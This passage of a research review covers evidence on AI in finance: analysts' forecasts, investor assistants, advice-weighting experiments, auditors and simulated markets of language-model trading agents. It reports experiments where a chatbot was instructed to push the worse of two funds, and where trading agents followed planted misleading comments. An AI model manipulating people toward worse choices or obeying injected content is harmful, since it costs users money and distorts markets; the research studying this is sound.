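The Italian result could also overstate how much ChatGPT had helped analysts. An analyst who has built a routine around ChatGPT will work badly in the month it disappears, even if the routine was no better than the old one, so the effect of the ban includes this disruption as well as the loss of any benefit from the tool. ChatGPT was only four months old at the time, so few analysts can have become very dependent on it, but some overstatement is still possible.

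Studies of brokers add to the disagreement. *AI-powered Analysts* found that forecasts were more accurate at brokers that had integrated more AI, partly because AI reduced the effects of decision fatigue, the decline in judgment as people make one decision after another. This is almost the reverse of the FactSet result, where the loss was largest on days when analysts revised several forecasts. Christ and colleagues describe a study by Shanthikumar and Yoo in which brokers that hired more AI specialists made more accurate forecasts, with larger gains for analysts who had previously been less accurate than their peers.

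Brokers that invest heavily in AI can probably afford better analysts, better data and more assistants, which may account for some of their accuracy. They also have people who can fit the tools to the analysts' work and stop bad uses. A small broker that gets an AI tool bundled with a data subscription may not have them. This difference in support would allow all of these findings to be true, and it fits the FactSet study's result for small teams. No study has yet tested this explanation by giving the same tool to analysts with and without such support.

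### What analysts say

Christ and colleagues surveyed 190 sell-side analysts at 140 investment firms and interviewed more than a dozen. They report that 58% of the analysts used AI at least "a little". Xue and colleagues cite the same survey as finding that 58% were reluctant to adopt it. The two figures may come from different questions, but Christ and colleagues' own account is the better guide to what they asked. Either way, use was light, averaging 1.77 on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (a great deal). If 42% answered 1, the rest averaged about 2.3.

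The most common use was summarising text, which 56 of the 190 mentioned. Eleven used AI to develop a forecasting model. Asked about benefits, 63 named a lighter workload or lower costs, and 17 (9%) named more accurate forecasts. Asked about obstacles, 105 (55%) named worries about accuracy or bias, and 102 named a lack of technical expertise or support. Some interviewees had seen AI tools summarise information incorrectly.

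The 9% is the share of surveyed analysts who named accuracy as a benefit, not the share whose forecasts improved. By the survey's figures, about 80 of the 190 did not use AI, so the share among users would be about 15%. An analyst who uses AI to edit reports would have no reason to mention accuracy.

Even a perfectly worded question would not tell us whether AI improved analysts' forecasts, because an analyst makes only one forecast for each company, with or without the tool, and cannot know what the other would have been. A change of 0.8 cents in the typical error, as in the example above, is also too small to notice among ordinary misses. Xue and colleagues could detect such a change because they had tens of thousands of forecasts, but the analysts themselves may not have noticed it.

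People may also understate how much they use AI. One analyst told interviewers that soon after he or she visited ChatGPT's website, the boss emailed to ask how the analyst had used it. The boss was looking for good ideas, but an analyst at a firm that tracks and discourages such visits might report no use at all. People who agree to fill in a survey about AI are also probably more interested in it than those who don't.

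A survey by Hebbia, which sells AI tools to financial firms, found more confidence in AI than Christ and colleagues' survey did. CFOtech Australia reports that 85% of Hebbia's respondents were at least somewhat confident in AI's factual accuracy when its answers were grounded in source documents, and that 49% called fast verification critical. Because Hebbia has a commercial interest and asked a different question, the difference between the two results doesn't measure a change in opinion. The emphasis on verification matches Xue and colleagues' account, in which analysts run out of time for checking.

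### Private investors and index funds

The best evidence on private investors links what they asked an AI to what they then bought. In *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, Baldinger (2026) studied customers of Mezzi, a US wealth-management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. Baldinger worked for Mezzi as an unpaid contractor and reports no financial interest in it. According to *Your Portfolio on AI* (2026) by Arpit Gupta, Baldinger's doctoral supervisor, the data include about 70,000 questions with their answers, along with the investors' trades and holdings at all the institutions they had linked to the platform.

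Most finance academics advise private investors to buy index funds rather than pick individual companies, and the assistant gave much the same advice. Investors asked about buying a fund in 3.5% of their questions, and the assistant recommended buying one in 18% of its answers. When an answer contained a recommendation to buy, investors acted on it within ten trading days 36% of the time.

Customers started using the assistant at different times, so Baldinger could compare the change in each new user's purchases with the change among other customers over the same months. After people started using it, the proportion of their purchases that went to index funds rather than individual shares rose by 7.6 percentage points, an increase of about 23%. The rise appeared in the first month and was still there nine months later.

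Baldinger translates this into return loss, the expected return an investor gives up by not holding a broad portfolio with the same overall risk. In theory, investors get no reward for bearing the risk peculiar to one company, because it largely cancels out in a broad portfolio. If someone's five technology shares have an expected return of 7% a year and a broad portfolio with the same overall risk has one of 9%, the return loss is 2 percentage points a year. Using the assistant reduced the loss by 0.43 points on average, or $430 a year on a portfolio of $100,000, and by 1.01 points for the least diversified investors. These are expected gains calculated from a theory of risk. In a year when a few technology companies do very well, an investor who followed the assistant could earn less.

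People might start asking an AI about their portfolio when they decide to tidy it up, in which case they would have bought more funds anyway. Changes to Mezzi's assistant help test whether its advice also affected purchases. In December 2025, Mezzi rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every question, to encourage recommendations of specific investments. It reversed the change in January. The share of answers that explicitly recommended buying rose from 18% to 33% and then fell to 6%. The share of purchases going into funds rose by 8 points and then fell by 8. Investors had no part in the change, so the assistant's advice, and not only their own plans, probably affected what they bought.

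Recommendations rose by 15 points and then fell by 27, though, while purchases rose and then fell by 8. Some investors may have kept buying funds out of habit after the advice became rarer. The turn of the year is also an unusual time for investing, because many Americans sell losing shares for tax reasons in December and put money into retirement accounts in January.

Gupta attributes much of the persuasion to personalisation. Investors followed the advice more often when the answer discussed their own holdings, but other personal details had no detectable effect.

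### The same persuasion with worse advice

Mezzi's customers did well because the advice was good, but it is less clear that they would have noticed bad advice. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) describes an experiment in which 3,700 people chose between two funds that tracked the same index, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. When the researchers told a chatbot to promote the worse fund, the share who chose the better one fell from 64% to 34%. Telling people that the bank had a financial interest in their choice made no difference.

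The advice also depends on the question. In a live test, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, asked several language models for share recommendations every day. The models recommended undiversified portfolios, mostly of companies getting a lot of media attention, and these earned no statistically significant abnormal return. When the investor hadn't named a share, about 90% of the buy recommendations from Mezzi's assistant were for funds. Someone who asks how to invest may therefore be steered to an index fund, while someone who asks which shares to buy gets a list of famous companies.

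The broker Public hopes that AI features will bring more users and more trades, and it found that almost half of the conversations with its AI research assistant were followed by a transaction within 24 hours, according to Axios' *Public launches AI-powered brokerage* (2025). Without a comparison group, that figure doesn't show whether the assistant caused the trades, since people who open a research assistant on a trading app are often about to trade already.

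Investors' own accounts suggest more caution than their trades do. In recent surveys cited by Baldinger, 54% to 70% of investors had used AI for investment information or decisions. In *AI financial advice lifts demand for human advisors, says Vanguard*, Almazora (2026) reports that a survey by the fund company found clients still trust human advisers slightly more than chatbots. Vanguard sells human advice, and investors might answer differently if an AI company asked. In another survey, cited by Xue and colleagues, 54% of investors who used generative AI to process information were concerned about its reliability and accuracy. None of these surveys recorded what respondents later bought, so they can't show whether the worried investors checked the AI's advice more carefully than the others or followed it just as often.

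## Experiments on how people weigh machine advice

Experiments can show how far people follow machine advice, because the researchers control the advice and record the response. The usual method, the judge-advisor design, has three steps. A participant makes an estimate, sees some advice, and may then revise the estimate. Researchers measure how far the person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

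If an analyst forecasts EPS of $2.00, sees a machine forecast of $2.10 and revises their own to $2.04, the weight on advice is 0.4, because they moved 4 cents of a possible 10. The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who copies it.

The ratio is unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If an analyst's first estimate were $2.00, the machine forecast were $2.01, and the analyst moved to $2.03 for some other reason, the weight would be 3. Researchers often cap the values at 0 and 1 to prevent this, but that hides anyone who moved away from the advice. Averages can also hide differences between people. A mean weight of 0.4 could come from a group in which everyone moved 40% of the way to the advice, or from one in which 40% copied the advice and the rest ignored it.

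The right weight depends on how good the advice is. If the analyst and the machine are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the best forecast is halfway between them. If one is more accurate, and neither is biased, the formula is

best weight = (analyst's typical error)² ÷ [(analyst's typical error)² + (machine's typical error)²]

If the analyst's typical error is 10 cents, the machine's is 5 cents, and the errors are uncorrelated, the best weight on the machine's forecast is 100 ÷ 125, or 0.8. The best weight is higher if the two tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because both work from the same accounts. At a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, it reaches 1, and the analyst's own forecast adds nothing. An analyst who gives this machine a weight of 0.4 is under-relying on it, though the same weight would be over-reliance on a machine whose forecasts were noise.

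### Two findings that seemed to conflict

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments with 2,367 people. In the first, participants used MBA students' applications to predict how well the students had done, and a statistical model made predictions from the same information. One group first watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result after each one. A second group made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

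People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, although it would have earned them $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for their own forecasts. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both their own results and the model's saw the model do better, and they were still among the least likely to choose it. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own mistakes, which were larger than the model's, did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

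Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported an apparently opposite result. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, then showed them all the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Those who thought it came from an algorithm gave the advice a weight of 0.45, and those who thought it came from other people gave it 0.30. The pattern held when people predicted the chart positions of songs and even whether one stranger would find another attractive.

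The two sets of results are compatible, because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. In Dietvorst's experiments, people who had seen no results either preferred the model or were about evenly split. Logg and colleagues repeated one of Dietvorst's tasks with 403 people and no feedback. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, and when it was their own, 66% did. People seem to start out trusting algorithms and somewhat overrating themselves, and they quickly lose trust in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake.

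In earnings forecasting, mistakes become public every quarter. Even Samaya's forecasts were less accurate than the consensus ten times within two weeks. An analyst who reacted like Dietvorst's participants might stop using a good forecasting system after one earnings season.

### Auditors and other professionals

Logg and colleagues also compared 301 members of the public with 70 people who worked in US national security. The public gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, while the professionals gave little weight to either. As a result, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm. The comparison covers only three events, and in one of them the advice gave a 12% chance to something that then happened, so it was better to ignore it.

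The best evidence from finance comes from auditors, who check whether a company's accounts are fair. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) gave auditors a case about a bank's allowance for loans that borrowers will not repay. If the allowance is too low, the bank's profit looks too high. The details here come from an earlier version of the paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*. The participants were 170 senior staff from the four largest accounting firms, with about four years' experience on average. All of them saw the same evidence from their own firm, which suggested that the bank had overstated its profit by $28 million. Half were told it came from the firm's human specialists, and half that it came from the firm's AI system.

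The researchers also varied how the bank had made its estimate. In one version it applied market data in a uniform way, and in the other it relied on the judgment of its loan officers. The table shows the average correction that auditors proposed, in millions of dollars:

| How the bank made its estimate | Evidence from human specialists | Evidence from the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform use of market data | 19.81 | 11.20 |
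| Judgment of loan officers | 22.13 | 19.94 |

When the bank's method looked systematic, auditors with AI evidence let $8.6 million more of the disputed profit stand. The systematic method was no more trustworthy, because the researchers had given the bank's managers equal room to bias the figure under either method. When the bank relied on judgment, the source of the evidence made no clear difference. The auditors seem to have doubted the AI mainly when the bank's method looked like a credible alternative.

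This result is somewhat fragile. The researchers excluded 29 people who answered questions about the case incorrectly, and the difference between the two rows is not statistically significant when they are included. The published version still reports smaller corrections with AI evidence, particularly when the client's inputs were relatively objective.

Auditors may also trust human experts less when those experts use AI. In an article published by the Illinois CPA Society (2026), researchers describe an experiment in which auditors discounted good advice from specialists because AI had supported it, and accepted more aggressive estimates from managers. The researchers attribute this to defensiveness, arguing that when firms keep praising digital skills, auditors feel the firm values their own skills less and think worse of experts who rely on AI.

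### When people follow bad advice

Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, found over-reliance instead. In their online experiment, which paid people according to their decisions, participants followed AI advice even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment. This often cost them money, and it also harmed third parties.

Advice that is sometimes good and sometimes bad gives a clearer test, because people who rely on it appropriately should follow only the good advice. In another version of the experiment in which a chatbot talked people into the worse of two index funds, the chatbot promoted the better one. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, report that this raised the share choosing the better fund by 23.6 percentage points. The good advice shifted choices almost as much as the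 bad advice had, so most people apparently could not tell the two apart. That isn't surprising, because one fund charged less for each purchase and the other less at the end, and working out which was cheaper took some arithmetic.

Human advisers who earned a commission for promoting a fund influenced participants less than the chatbot did. When participants believed the chatbot came from their bank, it moved 9.9 percentage points more of them to the better fund than the human advisers did, and 13.6 points more to the worse one. Most of the advisers were ordinary participants. The gap was smaller with working financial advisers, but it remained. The researchers had a language model, GPT-5 mini, rate how persuasive each conversation was, and the ratings accounted for a considerable share of the gap. But GPT-5 mini also powered the chatbot, so its ratings may be biased toward its own style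 of argument.

Forecasters can also rely heavily on AI. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants made a forecast and then saw two recommendations, one from a company's AI and one from a personal AI. In their final forecasts, they gave a weight of 0.35 to their own first forecast, 0.37 to the company's AI and 0.28 to the personal AI. The combined weight on the two AIs was 0.65, about twice the 0.30 to 0.35 that Logg and colleagues give as typical for human advice.

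The formula for weight on advice assumes the advice is fixed, but people who use a chatbot can influence its advice by what they ask. *The Double-Edged Mind*, an experiment with 374 people, found that those with access to a chatbot were more likely to invest in shares and to stay invested. It also reports that chatbots strengthened people's tendency to seek confirmation of what they already thought. Such a person might score a high weight on advice even though the advice mostly repeats their own view.

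### Blame and presentation

Feedback explains much of the difference between the early experiments, and expertise some of the rest. Someone choosing between two funds has little basis for rejecting a chatbot's argument, whereas an auditor can draw on years of training and a competing figure from the client.

Fear of blame may also lead professionals to discount AI advice. Participants in an online experiment risk only a small bonus and don't have to explain their choices. An auditor who proposes a $20 million correction has to defend it to a client who objects, and "the system calculated it" may sound weaker than a colleague's opinion. Dietvorst and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judged professionals more harshly for consulting an algorithm than for consulting a person. Discounting AI could therefore protect a professional's reputation even when it makes the work worse.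 But the auditors in Commerford's experiment discounted the AI even though they knew their firm approved of both sources. They rated the firm's view of the two as about equally favourable, at 5.92 out of 7 for the specialists and 5.61 for the AI. None of these experiments varied who answers for a mistake, which would be needed to test the effect of blame properly.

The form of the advice also changes how people respond to it. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) showed 285 US adults advice on eight financial decisions. The researchers kept the recommendation the same but separately varied the writing style (like an AI, an expert or an online community) and the label naming the source. Style had the strongest effect on how people judged the message and its safety, while an expert label mainly made the source seem more knowledgeable. People preferred the expert style even without labels. The study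 measured intentions, so it doesn't show that people would act on the advice. Still, it suggests that labelling advice as AI-generated will have little effect if the text sounds like an expert's.

Better presentation can also make people more accurate. LeCompte's *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors* describes a 2024 paper in which participants forecast companies' next-year earnings from earnings call transcripts. Compared with the raw transcripts, AI summaries written to suit the reader's knowledge improved accuracy by 18% for sophisticated participants and 7% for the others. The calls dated from 2010 to 2022, so look-ahead bias may account for part of the gain.

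### Do the usual remedies work?

*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) found that showing people which inputs had driven a model's answer reduced their over-reliance on the model for easy decisions but not for hard ones. People can use an explanation to catch a mistake only if they know enough to recognise it, and on hard decisions they often don't. For example, an analyst could see that a forecast uses an old tax rate, but might not notice that it puts too much weight on last year's sales growth.

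Explanations may do more to reduce under-reliance. In the experiment *Tell Me More?*, auditors who received a thin explanation of a specialist's methods had less to think through, and their judgments looked like algorithm aversion. Some apparent prejudice against machines may therefore be a reasonable response to evidence that lacks the detail needed to defend it.

Confidence scores help only if they match how often the model is right. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, gave GPT-4o ten years of monthly returns for a share and asked for a range that should contain the next return 80% of the time. Over 500 cases, the range contained it about 69% of the time. A simple range taken from the past returns did better, at 78%. Scores can also become less reliable without warning, as when GPT-4's accuracy fell after its knowledge cutoff but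 its confidence stayed the same. A firm could replace the model's own estimate with a record of how often its past ranges contained the actual return, provided that it started a new record for each new model.

Another common proposal is that people should decide before they see the advice, so that the model can't shape their first judgment. Experiments with the judge-advisor design already work this way, and participants still misjudge the advice. In one of Logg's experiments, participants made their own estimate and then saw advice that an algorithm had based on the estimates of 314 people. The advice deserved almost all the weight, but they gave it only 34%. Participants in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* also forecast first and then gave two AIs most of the weight. A direct comparison of deciding before and after seeing the advice found no evidence that deciding first reduces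 over-reliance.

Deciding first is also a weak check when the person and the model share a bias. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o, like the human forecasters in their data, expected recent share price movements to continue, although on average they reversed. An analyst who had independently reached the same forecast would find the agreement reassuring even though both forecasts were wrong. The practical benefit of deciding first is that it leaves a record of the analyst's own forecast. After a few quarters, a firm can score that forecast, the machine's forecast and the final one, and calculate how much weight the machine's should have had.

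Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people who avoid good models become willing to use them if they can adjust the forecasts, even slightly. These adjustments may worsen results. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) cites data from an AI-powered investment adviser whose customers acted on its recommendations, but those who intervened more had lower returns for the risk they took. These customers may simply have been worse investors, but limiting the size of adjustments would be a sensible precaution.

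### What a laboratory leaves out

Laboratory participants usually earn more for being accurate, but an analyst who adopts a machine's lower forecast may annoy the managers of a company that the analyst's employer wants as a client. Experiments therefore probably overstate how readily analysts would follow unwelcome advice.

These experiments may also make human judgment look less useful than it is. In Dietvorst's tasks, the person and the model had the same few facts, so there was little reason to overrule the model. A real analyst may have private information that the model lacks. Experimenters also know which advice is good, while an analyst at work has to find out, often with several reports due on the same day. A participant with one estimate to make doesn't face that time pressure, but FactSet's users did, and their forecasts became relatively less accurate when they were busy.

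Laboratory sessions are dull, and *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* raises the possibility that long series of similar tasks make participants complacent, so that they accept the AI's answers more readily than they would at work. The study tested this by comparing one long session with several short ones. The task was to guess a person's profession.

Experiments with professionals also become outdated quickly. Only 4% of the auditors in Commerford's experiment had worked with an AI system on an audit. Auditors who now use one every week may treat its output like any other evidence, or may have seen enough of its mistakes to discount it further.

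## Theory and simulations of many users sharing similar models

The experiments so far followed one person weighing one source of advice. When most of a profession adopts the same source, everyone can end up worse off, even if the source is better than what each of them used before. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved this for hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). The harm in their model occurs in ordinary times, whereas people had mainly worried that a shared algorithm would fail all its users at once when conditions changed.

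### A better tool that leaves everyone worse off

Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can use a ranking from its own recruiter or from an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. A recruiter ranks the best one first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Under one of the paper's two models of how rankings go wrong, the average value of a firm's hire is:

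| | Rival uses its own recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiter | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

The algorithm gives a firm a better hire whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it. Each then gets 6.18 on average, but each would have got 6.21 if both had kept their recruiters.

Sharing a list hurts the firm that chooses last. If two firms use the same list, the first takes the top candidate and the second always gets the runner-up. If the second firm has its own list, it loses its favourite only when the first firm has the same favourite. Its favourite is on average better than its runner-up, so a separate list is worth having even if it is slightly less accurate.

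The effect is usually small. In one of the paper's examples, the shared algorithm lowers the total value of the hires by about 4%. In another, with three firms, each firm's average falls from 0.552 to 0.551. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the recruiters, everyone gains from it. The result also depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. Under one standard model, sharing a list makes no difference, and in some cases with many candidates it helps. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) studied a related hiring market and found no serious risk to overall welfare.

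Hiring differs from forecasting because only one firm can hire a candidate, while any number of analysts can publish the same forecast. Investors are more like hiring firms, because the first fund to buy an underpriced share gets the best price. Analysts who share a model harm the consensus forecast.

### Ten models worth two

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied what happens when many AI agents trade the same share. They split each agent's trade into a corrective part and a remainder. The corrective part responds to the gap between the share's price and its value, and pushes the price towards that value. Suppose a share worth $120 trades at $100, and an agent usually buys 1.2 shares for each dollar of gap. Its corrective part is 24 shares, so if it buys 30, the remainder is 6. The gap doesn't explain those 6 shares, but they aren't necessarily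 a mistake. The agent may have bought them because the price was rising or because of a news story.

Unrelated remainders mostly cancel out, as analysts' independent mistakes do in a consensus. If the remainders are correlated, part of them survives any amount of averaging:

variance of the average remainder = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Here N is the number of models, σ² is the variance of one model's remainder, and ρ is the average correlation between two models' remainders. The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second, called the floor, does not depend on N.

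Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. The effective number of forecasters is the number of independent models that would give the same variance:

| Number of models | Variance of the average | Variance if the models were independent | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 1.7 |
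| 10 | 0.011 | 0.002 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.00002 | 2.1 |

Ten models are therefore equivalent to about two independent ones, and another 990 add almost nothing. Other measurements have been even lower. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a study of a prediction market in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

By the same arithmetic, a consensus could get worse while every analyst improves. Suppose ten analysts each have a typical error of 10 cents a share, with a correlation of 0.1 between their errors. The typical error of their average is 4.4 cents. If they all adopt similar AI models that cut each analyst's typical error to 7 cents but raise the correlation to 0.48, the typical error of the consensus rises to 5.1 cents. The typical spread of their forecasts would also fall, from 9.5 cents to about 5. An investor who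 takes agreement among analysts as a sign of certainty would become more confident even though the consensus had become less accurate.

A large enough gain in accuracy outweighs the correlation. If the models cut each analyst's error to 5 cents, the consensus error would fall to 3.6 cents, lower than before. These numbers are invented, except for the correlation of 0.48, which Ross and colleagues measured on trades rather than earnings forecasts. Analysts who share a model but add their own information would probably be less correlated than that.

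### Do abler models behave more alike?

To get these figures, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between price and value, the recent price trend, the share's volatility and analysts' opinions. They averaged five answers from each model to each scenario, removed the part of each average that responded to the gap, and calculated how strongly the remainders correlated between each pair of models.

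The correlation was higher for pairs of models that scored better on general tests of ability. Ability and whether the two models came from the same company together explained 48% or 58% of the differences in correlation between pairs, depending on the test. Coming from the same company made no significant difference by itself. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying models from several providers would not deal with the main cause of the correlation.

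The evidence is weaker than it looks. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so each model appears in six pairs, and one unusual model could affect the result a lot. The paper lists two models from each of four companies, so at most four pairs shared a provider. With so few, the study could have missed even a substantial effect of sharing a provider.

A rising correlation is also not enough to support the title's claim that better models can create riskier systems. The floor is ρσ², and more capable models may have smaller remainders, which would lower σ². If the correlation rose from 0.4 to 0.6 while σ² fell from 0.030 to 0.015, the floor would fall from 0.012 to 0.009. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the floor rises only if the correlation grows faster than the variance shrinks. They show that the correlation rises with ability but don't report how the variance changes.

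Telling AI models to give different answers only partly works. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues asked people and 16 language models open-ended questions, such as naming a city. When two players were rewarded for giving the same answer, copies of the same model matched 72% of the time and people 31%. When they were rewarded for giving different answers, copies matched 27% of the time and people 4%. Pairs of different models matched less often than copies, but the pattern was the same. Increasing the randomness of the models' answers made them differ more, but still less than people's. A firm that asks one model for several independent opinions will therefore probably get less variety than it would from several analysts.

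### One share, one story

Ross and colleagues then put language models into a simulated market for a single share. They set its true value at 100, raised it to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds, and cut it to 90 after two thirds. AI agents traded alongside "noise traders", who buy and sell at random. Each agent saw the price, its own cash and shares, and a noisy estimate of the true value. Buying pushed the price up and selling pushed it down. All the AI agents in each market used the same model.

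When the AI agents had sound information, the price stayed closer to the true value as they replaced more of the noise traders, for all three models tested. When all the traders were AI agents, the average gap between the price and the true value was 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet had the highest test scores of the three but left the largest gap, because it traded least in response to a given gap.

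The researchers next gave every agent eight comments in each round, all claiming that the estimate of the true value was 25% to 30% too high. This reversed the earlier result, and the average gap in a market made up only of AI agents was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. When the true value jumped to 120, the agents should have bought, but the comments led many of them to sell. Every order had pushed the price the right way when the comments were neutral, but with the misleading comments, the share fell to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet.

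The comparison overstates the danger in two ways. The comments also included instructions to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measures how well the models follow instructions. And noise traders ignore comments, so the comments could not mislead them. A fairer comparison would be with human investors who had read the same eight comments. The experiment does show that the agents' effect on the market depends heavily on the information they share, since the same models helped the market in one condition and harmed it in the other.

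A market with one share also leaves out much of what could soften or worsen the effect:

- Investors can't move their money to another share.
- No quarterly report arrives to show that the comments were wrong. A false story about a real company's profits would face that test within months.
- No hedge fund with better information buys while the price is too low.
- The dealer who quotes prices always charges the same spread. Real dealers tend to charge more or withdraw when prices move sharply, which would make the swings larger.

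### Copying the crowd

Experiments by two Federal Reserve economists suggest the opposite. Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested language models for herding, which means ignoring your own information to follow other traders. They repeated an experiment that other researchers had run with 32 finance professionals. Players trade an asset that turns out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each sees the price, what earlier players did, and a private signal that is right 70% of the time.

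In one version of the game, the four models followed their own signals in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. In another, the dealer who set the price could not be sure that trades carried any information, so the price moved too little after each trade and following the crowd could be profitable. In that version, the models followed their own signals in 97% of decisions and the professionals in 51%. The models never followed the crowd against their own signal, and in the few cases where they ignored the signal, they traded against the crowd.

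They herded less partly because they ignored what the other players had done. In one round, earlier players had mostly bought and the price was 62. A model with a bad signal reasoned that the asset had a 30% chance of being worth 100, so its expected value was 30, and decided to sell. But the earlier purchases were good evidence that the asset was valuable. Given those purchases, its expected value was 83 even with the bad signal, so the right decision was to buy.

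Banks would probably train such mistakes out of a trading system. Once Hansen and Lee told the models when herding would be profitable, the models herded in 47% of decisions in the second version, and their average profit rose from about 4 to 15 in the game's currency. So the low rate of herding may not hold in systems built to make money.

Herding is also a different problem from monoculture. In the game, each player gets a separate signal, so players who follow their own signals act differently from one another. In a real market, a hundred agents may read the same earnings report with the same model and all reach the same view without copying one another. Hansen and Lee say that monoculture is not the focus of their work. In *AI and Financial Stability*, a discussion of their study, Liu points out that almost all the information available to AI is public, so it is unclear what would count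 as an agent's private signal.

One of their extra tests comes closer to testing monoculture. The researchers made red signals mean good news and green signals mean bad news, the reverse of the usual association in Western markets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then made the wrong trade every time, buying on bad news and selling on good, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. If a market were full of investors using the older model, they would all have made the same mistake together.

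Models also seem less prone than people to price bubbles. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that models mostly priced an asset close to its true value in a setting where people usually produce bubbles and crashes. The models also ended up with more similar portfolios than people do. Their skill at forecasting prices varied widely between models, so results from four models may not hold for others. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), no experiment has yet tested whether agents follow the crowd more when markets are under stress.

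### Remedies for selling at the same time

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated a market with 20 shares instead of one, using real US share returns from 1990 to 2022. AI agents managed portfolios for many clients. Each agent formed a view of the shares, chose a portfolio, checked its risk every day and traded. The agents ran on models from a few companies, in proportion to each company's share of real chatbot use, which was 80.5% for the largest.

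Kohli calculated that the agents' views were equivalent to those of about 2.0 independent investors, however many clients the agents served. Even with a very large number of equally sized model companies, the figure would rise only to 3.5. Kohli took the correlation between companies' models from Ross and colleagues' paper, so this calculation does not separately confirm their result.

Surprisingly, similar views among agents did not make the whole market fall further. Kohli measured five-day falls caused by the agents' own trading that were so large they occurred only 1% of the time. With agents managing 5% of the market, these falls were about 1.4%, and they were no larger when one company supplied every agent than when all the views were independent. An agent that dislikes one share usually sells it to buy another, so shared views mostly move money between shares.

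The market-wide falls came from automatic risk rules. Half of the agents had a volatility target, which cuts a client's shareholdings when prices start to swing more. Some had a drawdown control, which halves the holdings once a client has lost 15%. These rules protect each client, but they make many agents sell at the same time, which pushes prices down and triggers more selling. Advisers that had identical views but reviewed each client once a month caused falls only about half to two thirds as large.

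Kohli tested each remedy on the same simulated markets:

| Remedy | Change in the worst market falls |
|---|---|
| Ten model companies of equal size | No clear change |
| Random variation added to each agent's views | No clear change to +12% |
| Each trade spread over five days | −24% |
| A limit on agents' trading on days when it is heavy | −35% |
| Different risk thresholds for different clients | −52% |
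| The last three together | −63% |

The combination had no measurable cost to clients, and it reduced the falls by 59% to 70% under 14 other sets of assumptions. Random variation was the worst remedy. In its strongest form, it made agents trade so much that it cost clients the equivalent of more than 2% a year.

The best remedy depended on the rule. Giving agents different thresholds worked best for volatility targets, because all agents see the same rise in volatility at the same time. Slower trading worked best for drawdown controls, which sell a lot at once. In another simulated market, Wang and Saxena found that automatic halts and loss limits outside the model removed the crashes.

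Earnings forecasts are more likely to distort the price of one company than of the whole market. Kohli also measured how much single shares moved relative to the rest. Advice tailored more closely to each client reduced these movements by 10% to 15%. Having ten model companies of equal size made no clear difference when agents acted cautiously on their views, but reduced the movements by about 5% when agents acted on them more strongly. Kohli recommends both changes.

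Having several providers helped more when one of them failed. Kohli gave one company's agents a false, pessimistic view for five days. The market fell by about 1% when that company served 80% of clients, and by 0.2% when it was one of ten equal companies. But when the false view reached every company's model, as a widely reported false story might, the market fell by about 1.2% in both cases.

Kohli's agents follow fixed rules rather than running on language models, and no other investors step in to buy when the agents push prices too low, so the simulated falls are probably larger than real ones would be. The size of the remedies' effects is therefore uncertain, but the case for staggering thresholds and slowing trades doesn't depend on knowing which models other firms use. The case for diversifying models does depend on that, and Ross and colleagues point out that each firm has a reason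 to choose the most capable model available, even if the market would be better off with more variety.

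## Signs of correlated model use in real markets

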